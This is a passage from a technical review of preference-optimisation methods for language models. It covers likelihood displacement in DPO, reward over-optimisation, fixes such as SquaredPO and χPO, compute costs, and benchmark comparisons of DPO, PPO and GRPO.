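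This happens because every token's score depends on the same vector h, which represents the text so far. Each token also has its own vector W, and its score is the inner product of h and W. To widen the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens, training moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which changes the scores of the other tokens too.

Suppose the first coordinate of each token vector stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, −1). Moving h by this amount lowers the score of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 4, which widens the gap between them as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which directly helps "No", so displacement occurs only when the effect of moving h outweighs this.

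For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the vectors h over all positions, which gives H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one. They then measure similarity as

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict the fall.

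Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model ranked them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training aimed only to make the model refuse. Gemma 2B's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Each model wrote its own training pairs, so a mismatch between the data and the starting policy did not cause the drop.

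### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a cause of displacement that doesn't require similar responses. Once the chosen and rejected responses differ, their later tokens have different preceding text, and DPO lowers the probability of those tokens in the rejected response without specifying replacements. In a softmax, a gradient step that lowers one token's probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these gains the most.

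The next table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the scores of four tokens.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| After a step against D | 95.7% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| After a step against A | 88.5% | 8.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

The step against D lowers D's probability by less than one percentage point but raises A's by almost six. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not rejected. The step against A has no such effect. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the rejected text is already unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote the data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 work that extends this analysis, gives this as a reason why pairs sampled from the current policy produce better results.

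Ren and Sutherland checked the prediction on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

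### A penalty that covers only the data

Displacement can also occur at an exact optimum, even if nothing in the training process causes it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss follows from more than one objective, including the KL-regularised objective and the same objective with a penalty summed only over responses in the dataset.

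Let t be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Each response contributes π_ref(y|x) × t log t to the KL divergence. This contribution is negative when t is between 0 and 1, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The contributions of all responses add up to at least zero, but the total over a subset can be negative. Suppose the penalty includes only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the best policy under this penalty gives each response in the data at most about 37% of its reference probability.

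In the three-response example, cutting the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 from 40% to 14.7% each leaves 70.6% for response 3. The incomplete penalty is then −0.29, while the true KL divergence is 0.60. The proof shows that the DPO loss is compatible with such policies, but it doesn't show that training will reach them.

Pipano and colleagues propose replacing t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, so lowering a response's probability below its reference value does not reduce this term. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, β/t replaces β as the coefficient for each response. If a chosen response becomes half as likely as under the reference policy, its coefficient doubles and a further fall raises the loss more.

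Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on the Reddit summaries for four epochs, once with DPO and once with SquaredPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

### When displacement matters

A good policy may need to make chosen responses less likely. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, the optimal policy moves probability from both to better ones. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the optimal policy lowers A from 50% to 17.9% and B from 30% to 29.2%, even though B is chosen over A.

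Song and colleagues show that DPO can find such a policy even if the best response never appears in the data. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) before normalising. If labellers compare only A and B, and 73% prefer B, DPO with β = 1 sets θ to 1. This gives C its optimal probability of 52.9%, although C was never compared. But the same data would raise C to 52.9% even if it were the worst response. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the loss on the pairs does not measure.

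*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to expect some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses. If prior fine-tuning on these responses has made the reference policy match their distribution, their average log-ratio equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy moves. Song and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because the reference policy usually resembles the source of both the chosen and rejected responses. In the experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after a certain point.

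Displacement alone is thus a poor warning sign. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often benign in that setting. It is more dangerous when the two responses are nearly alike and their opposite is harmful, as with pairs of refusals, or when training continues for a long time. A large likelihood gap between the chosen and rejected responses doesn't show that training is going well, because the gap can grow while both likelihoods collapse.

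### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the output falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but the same pattern occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, at seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. Runs with a small β typically did best after a quarter of an epoch and then deteriorated. The smallest model drifted furthest, and IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation.

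Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the win rate. The KL divergence was a better one. With d as its square root, the win rates roughly followed

d ( a − b log d )

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found this relationship for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The shared curve doesn't establish a shared cause, because a simple quadratic in d fitted the DPO results about equally well.

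Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that a limited set of pairs does not fully determine the policy. They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with one preference pair. With all three losses, sequences outside the data gained substantial probability, while both sequences in the pair became less likely. The lack of constraint explains how a policy can drift to bad responses, but it does not by itself explain why quality improves first.

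### Repairs that use only the data

The simplest fix adds a likelihood term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. In the three-response example with one pair, any λ above about 0.11 gives the 60%, 20%, 20% policy a lower loss than the one with 89% on response 3. However, the term depends only on the probability of the chosen response. A policy of 40%, 0.1% and 59.9% keeps response 1 at its starting probability but triples the probability of response 3.

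In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. The refusal rate rose further when they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, as measured by a length-adjusted version of their score. Displacement returned when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, so filtering worked only if they discarded most of the data.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that a model can lose abilities even when the probability of the chosen responses barely changes. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial text with a length-normalised DPO loss and a likelihood term. The chosen responses stayed at about their original probability, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts from filings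 barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The experiment did not include a run without the likelihood term, so it can't show whether the term reduced the damage.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a similar term, which averages log π over the reference policy's responses, doesn't generally prevent over-optimisation. Existing guarantees for this term require a convex policy class, meaning that the network can represent every mixture of any two policies it can represent, and language models don't meet this requirement.

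They argue that the KL divergence is itself too weak a penalty. They measure coverage by the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. Subtracting one from this average and halving the result gives the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared penalty directly penalises poor coverage. For the policy that raises a one-in-a-billion response to 10%, the KL divergence is only 1.75, but the average ratio is about 10 million.

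Their method, χPO, combines the two divergences by changing one line of DPO, replacing log t with t + log t, where t is again the ratio to the reference probability. This greatly reduces the effect of errors in the reward. If a rare response would keep its reference probability under the correct reward, overrating it by one unit with β = 0.05 multiplies its optimal probability by about 18 under χPO, compared with about 485 million under a KL penalty.

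Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For DPO and PPO, it can depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. But χPO computes its loss only on the pairs. In the example with one pair and β = 1, its loss is lower for the policy with 89% on response 3 (0.077) than for the 60%, 20%, 20% policy (0.116), so it doesn't correct the drift there. The guarantee applies to many pairs drawn from the reference policy, and 36% of those pairs would include response 3.

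Pipano and colleagues compared χPO with DPO and SquaredPO in their summarisation experiment. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Both alternatives prevented most of DPO's decline, but neither clearly improved on the starting model. After one epoch, DPO was at least as good as either alternative, so stopping it early would have worked as well here.

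Another approach is to limit how strongly DPO pushes down the probability of rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, a 2025 analysis of DPO's two gradient terms, suggests that learning from rejected responses helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, so removing the push altogether may hurt generalisation. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) therefore weaken it only once a rejected response has become unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor that falls from near 1 towards 0 as the typical token's probability drops below about 10%.

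With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 nats and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by about 1.2 nats and that of unrelated ones fell by less than 4. The gap between chosen and rejected responses was under 9 nats with the gate, compared with 14.5 with DPO.

Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tune on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat one trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge, and in 60% with Claude as the judge. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried this method, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats, slightly more than with ordinary DPO.

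*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the loss. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and its optimiser avoids regions of high curvature.

### Reward-model errors under PPO

PPO's sampled penalty measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the reward model is accurate on the responses that have become more likely. If the reward model scores an unjudged response too highly, the KL-regularised optimum can still put most of its probability on that response, as in the modified version of Xu and colleagues' counterexample.

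Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied such errors by using a fixed reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels and then optimised against the second. Raising the second model's score too far could lower the first model's score, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. The two high-divergence summarisation runs by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues show the same problem with PPO.

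PPO can counter drift from the reference policy during training if β is large enough. Someone using DPO can sample from saved checkpoints, measure the divergence and stop the run, but the DPO loss does not push the policy back.

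## Costs and measured results of PPO and direct objectives

DPO lacks a penalty on the policy's own responses, but it needs fewer models in memory than PPO, no text generation during training and fewer settings.

### Memory and computing time

A model in training takes much more memory than a frozen one, because the program also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A common setup with Adam uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 bytes for a frozen one. The next table applies these figures to models of 7 billion parameters and leaves out the working memory for each batch.

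| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value network | reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| SimPO, ORPO | policy | none | 112 GB |

GRPO drops PPO's value network, which saves 112 GB. DPO drops the reward model as well, but this saves only another 14 GB, so GRPO needs almost as little memory as DPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a program can also compute their reference log-probabilities once before training and then unload the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists this as a way to save memory.

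Generating responses also takes a lot of time, because the model produces one token at a time, whereas a training pass processes all the tokens of a finished response together. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) timed GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight responses per prompt and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each step took 11.2 seconds: 7.8 for generating responses, 1.1 for scoring them and 2.3 for updating the model.

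DPO avoids this overhead but is still slower than supervised fine-tuning, because it trains on two responses per prompt and runs the reference model on both. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three epochs on one H100 take 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO.

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the GPU-hours each method used with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four H100s and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. The table leaves out the supervised stage that all the methods share.

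| | Reward model, GPU-hours | Policy, GPU-hours | Total, GPU-hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 4.7 hours |
| GRPO | 12.5 | 18.1 | 30.6 | 7.7 hours |
| PPO | 12.5 | 45.6 | 58.1 | 14.5 hours |

PPO used about three times as much compute as DPO. All of the extra compute GRPO used over DPO went into training the reward model, which a team can reuse for many runs. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so generating them took little compute. The gap was wider in Li's experiments on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where DPO took 0.33 GPU-hours and a version of GRPO took 2.8.

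Larger projects often use both kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Post-training took about nine days, and the team ran each stage several times to choose learning rates and other settings. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

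### What direct methods still need

DPO has fewer settings to tune than PPO, but the search isn't always shorter. He and colleagues tried 24 combinations for DPO (six values of β and four learning rates) and 15 for PPO. They had first needed to make other changes to stabilise PPO, such as training the value network alone for 50 steps and penalising responses that never end. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used about 11,000 H100 GPU-hours on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A team training one model would need far less compute, but would still have to run some of the same tests.

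The learning rate matters a great deal. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model to give safe answers and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how much DPO raised the average reward-model score within a fixed range of KL divergence for each task.

| β | Safety, rate 10⁻⁷ | Safety, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Safety, 10⁻⁶ | Summaries, 10⁻⁷ | Summaries, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Summaries, 10⁻⁶ |
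|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With β = 0.01 on the safety task, a tenfold increase in the learning rate removed more than two thirds of the gain. On the summarisation task, the lowest learning rate was the worst at every β. The best learning rate therefore depends on the model and task as well as on β, and a value taken from another project may work badly.

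DPO also depends on the reference policy and the choice of pairs. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of both on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's creators released.

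| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the starting model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

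Fine-tuning on responses from the dataset brought DPO's reference policy closer to its training data, which raised the safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful, because only those pairs had labels based on helpfulness. PPO reached almost complete safety without these changes, though it also became more helpful with a better starting model.

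DPO also needs a stopping point, which developers can't find from its training data. When He et al. let DPO move further from the reference policy, its accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the starting model rose and then fell. To find the peak, developers have to generate responses from several checkpoints and have people or another model judge them. In the study of DPO's settings, evaluation took more than a quarter of all GPU-hours.

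### The first comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled experiment, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The team ran DPO with four values of β and PPO with four KL targets, and measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 training steps. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's scores as its training reward.

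PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy for a given reward and β, so this result reflects how closely each algorithm approached it. PPO did worse despite using the true reward, so reward-model errors can't explain the gap. PPO had also fallen short of the optimum in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment test.

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on human preference data to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither method had trained on, with a win rate of 36% compared with PPO's 26%.

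These figures are for models that always pick their most likely next token, except that DPO's summaries in the human comparison were generated with slight randomness. With more randomness, PPO's results fell towards those of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's were much steadier. The team had hardly tuned β for DPO. In dialogue, the public PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

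Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 with a carefully tuned PPO that included the additions from their ablation. On HH-RLHF dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset, with PPO winning 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

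The differences were far larger in programming. The next table shows the share of problems solved on the introductory level of APPS and on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per CodeContests problem and could submit ten of them after a check on public tests. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on new samples from the model.

| | APPS, 7 billion parameters | APPS, 13 billion | APPS, 34 billion | CodeContests, 34 billion |
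|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not run | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The model scored zero because training broke it. After one epoch, it wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than its own attempts, and Ren and Sutherland showed that DPO can badly damage a model when it lowers the probability of text that is already unlikely. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented this.

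PPO also received better information because its reward came directly from the test cases, without a reward model or preference data. Iterative DPO used the same tests on APPS to label five programs per problem, but it did worse than the supervised model at every size. When none of the five programs was correct, the team used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so some of the pairs again contained text from another source. The results show that PPO can learn a great deal from reliable tests, but they provide little evidence about which method makes better use of human comparisons.

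### Separating the data from the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on the same preference data. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. For each of five datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using a reward model and prompts from that dataset for PPO. They then averaged the results of 11 benchmarks in six categories.

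| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data made a much bigger difference. Training Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. The way responses were scored mattered as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and averaging the separate scores gave a result 0.7 points higher than using the overall score.

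PPO's advantage over DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than one point. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to reason step by step, which may account for the gain in reasoning.

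Developers using PPO can also improve the separate reward model. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on UltraFeedback raised PPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more datasets raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the overall average of the policy trained with it fell slightly, to 61.6.

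### Li's controlled runs

Li compared methods in about 240 training runs with the same code and optimiser, using GSM8K problems to train Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. The preference pairs consisted of the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's solutions. The online method in the next table is a version of GRPO that samples four answers per problem and computes its loss token by token. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

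| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, looser format rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| Online GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

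At 1.5 billion parameters, online training beat DPO by 8.9 points and supervised fine-tuning by 3.6, but at 0.5 billion it was slightly worse than DPO. Li suggests that a model has to solve enough problems by itself before it can learn from its own successes. The choice of online loss mattered more than the choice between online and offline training. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, and the worse one failed numerically.

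The online runs had no KL penalty, so they did not optimise the KL-regularised objective. The 8.9-point gap is therefore between DPO and unpenalised reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show how well PPO or GRPO would do with the same β. Li didn't run the online method at 3 or 7 billion parameters because it needed two GPUs per run.

The missing 7-billion-parameter run matters because the ranking of the offline methods reversed at that size. SimPO went from last to first, and supervised fine-tuning from first to last. Part of the reversal comes from the main test's scoring, which accepts only answers in a set format that SimPO's model followed very reliably. Under a looser rule for finding the answer, DPO comes first and SimPO falls to fourth of the five. Supervised fine-tuning is last under both rules, so format alone doesn't explain its decline.

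Li also trained 20 variants of DPO, including plain DPO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that the loss function changes accuracy by only about one point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The evidence for that estimate is weaker than it looks. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but the difference wasn't significant under the strict threshold Li used to allow for 19 comparisons. Since the test couldn't confirm a four-point gain, it can't rule out smaller ones. A bug also gave many of the runs the same data order whatever the random seed. After fixing it, Li repeated the main comparison with three seeds, and every IPO run beat every DPO run by at least 2.4 points.

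SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities has to be about 150 times as high for the chosen response as for the rejected one to meet the loss's target margin. In a separate study, He et al. searched β from 0.5 to 2.5, and their best SimPO runs came within two points of DPO on dialogue.

These differences nearly vanished on MATH, a set of competition problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods Li tested there scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points. None of the models had trained on MATH, so this result concerns how well the gains transfer to harder problems. The methods might still differ if the models trained on such problems.

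### Why the verdicts differ

Tuning alone can determine whether PPO or DPO scores higher. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran PPO with 13 combinations of settings on their safety task, and the gain in reward ranged from 0.92 to 2.08. The best of 18 DPO runs gained 1.69, more than six of the 13 PPO runs. A comparison that tunes only one of the two methods could easily favour that one. GRPO was less sensitive to tuning, with gains between 1.89 and 2.12 across the settings tested.

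The ranking of the methods can also reverse depending on the task and the evaluator. He et al. compared these methods as baselines for their own, tuning all of them on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They had GPT-5.2 compare the responses with those of the supervised model, and also scored the dialogue responses with a reward model not used in training.

| | Dialogue, win rate | Dialogue, reward score | UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rate |
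|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 68.7% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.4% |
| PPO | 80.9% | 7.8 | 72.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 70.6% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 73.3% |

On dialogue, GPT-5.2 rated DPO above PPO and GRPO, but the reward model gave DPO the lowest score of the five methods. For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on AlpacaEval 2 instructions, GPT-5.2 ranked DPO last. PPO's dialogue win rate varied by about three points between random seeds, compared with half a point for DPO, so a single PPO run could have scored above or below DPO.

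Other recent comparisons also have no consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods on small models, averaging scores over eight kinds of task. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94, the starting model 4.84, and the other five methods between 4.59 and 4.70. On Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO scored highest at 6.62, followed by DPO at 6.45, while PPO's 6.23 was below the starting model's 6.33. ORPO scored only 2.12 on that model, although it had the highest average among Li's 20 variants.

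Few studies compare DPO and online methods at equal KL divergence, which matters because their performance changes differently as the policy moves away from the reference. He et al. found that DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at similar, low KL divergences. At higher divergences, DPO's win rate fell, while GRPO's was still rising at the end of the tested range. The length of training may therefore affect which method a study favours, with shorter runs favouring DPO and longer ones GRPO.

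Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods within the same range of KL divergence and estimated the most reward any policy could gain in that range. They made this estimate by sampling 10,000 responses per prompt from the starting model and weighting them by exp(r/β), following the formula for π*. The table shows each method's best gain.

| | Safety, up to 9.1 nats | Summaries, up to 8.0 nats |
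|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.22 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.28 |
| Best of n samples | 2.72 | 0.39 |
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | 0.39 |

PPO and GRPO had an advantage in this test because they trained on the same reward model that scored the results, while DPO used only preference pairs. DPO still matched PPO on summaries. On both tasks, GRPO fell short of the limit by more than it beat DPO. Choosing the best of n samples came close to the limit without training the policy, but at the upper end of the KL range it required almost 10,000 responses per prompt.

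## Why fresh samples help, and how to add them without PPO

Comparisons between DPO and PPO usually change several things at once. PPO has a different loss, a separate reward model and a steady supply of new responses, and any of these could explain its better results. The new responses are the most puzzling of these explanations, because the reward model's labels for them add no human judgement, yet training on those labels often gives a better policy. To find out why, several teams have kept the direct loss and changed only the responses it trains on.

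### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss needs two responses to a prompt and a label. The formula is the same whoever wrote the responses, so the policy in training can write them itself. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual procedure, called iterative DPO:

1. Fit a reward model to the human pairs.
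2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt in a new set of prompts.
3. Score the responses with the reward model, and keep the best and the worst as the chosen and rejected response.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Return to the second step with the updated policy.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch. The policy generates responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy is updated once before it generates the next batch.

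Each round also needs a reference policy. Keeping the original SFT model as the reference preserves the original penalty. Swamy and colleagues instead use the policy that generated the responses, which lets the trained policy move further from the SFT model with every round.

The earlier example with one labelled pair shows the effect of fresh samples. In that example, β is 1 and the reference policy gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Offline DPO assigned a low loss to a policy with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 89%, because response 3 was not in the labelled pair. If we sample new pairs from that policy, about 18% of them will contain responses 1 and 3. Suppose the reward model scores response 1 higher. The implicit reward of response 1 is 2.88 lower than that of response 3, so the pair has a loss of 2.93 and nearly the maximum weight, and training moves probability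 away from response 3. But if the reward model wrongly scores response 3 higher, training on the same pair moves the policy further towards response 3.

None of this requires PPO's value network, advantage estimates or clipping. The loss and the source of the responses are separate choices:

| | Fixed responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on preference pairs | DPO, IPO | online DPO, iterative DPO |
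| Policy gradient weighted by reward | REINFORCE adapted to stored responses | PPO, RLOO, GRPO |

The bottom left combination is less familiar. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) gives two principles for making it work: restraining the policy updates and deliberately choosing which responses to train on.

Online DPO loses some of DPO's savings in memory and compute, because it has to keep a reward model loaded, as GRPO does, and generate text during training.

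Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish offline training, which uses a fixed dataset, from off-policy training, which uses responses that the current policy did not generate. For example, if the starting model generates a dataset once, training on it is offline, but the first updates are on-policy.

### The same loss on human pairs and on new ones

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online runs. The offline runs used human-labelled pairs. For the online runs, the team fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint with one added linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from a policy and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. All other settings stayed the same. The table gives win rates against human-written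 summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, over three seeds.

| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on the human pairs, two epochs | 52.2% | not given |
| DPO on new pairs from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the human pairs, then on new pairs from the resulting model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

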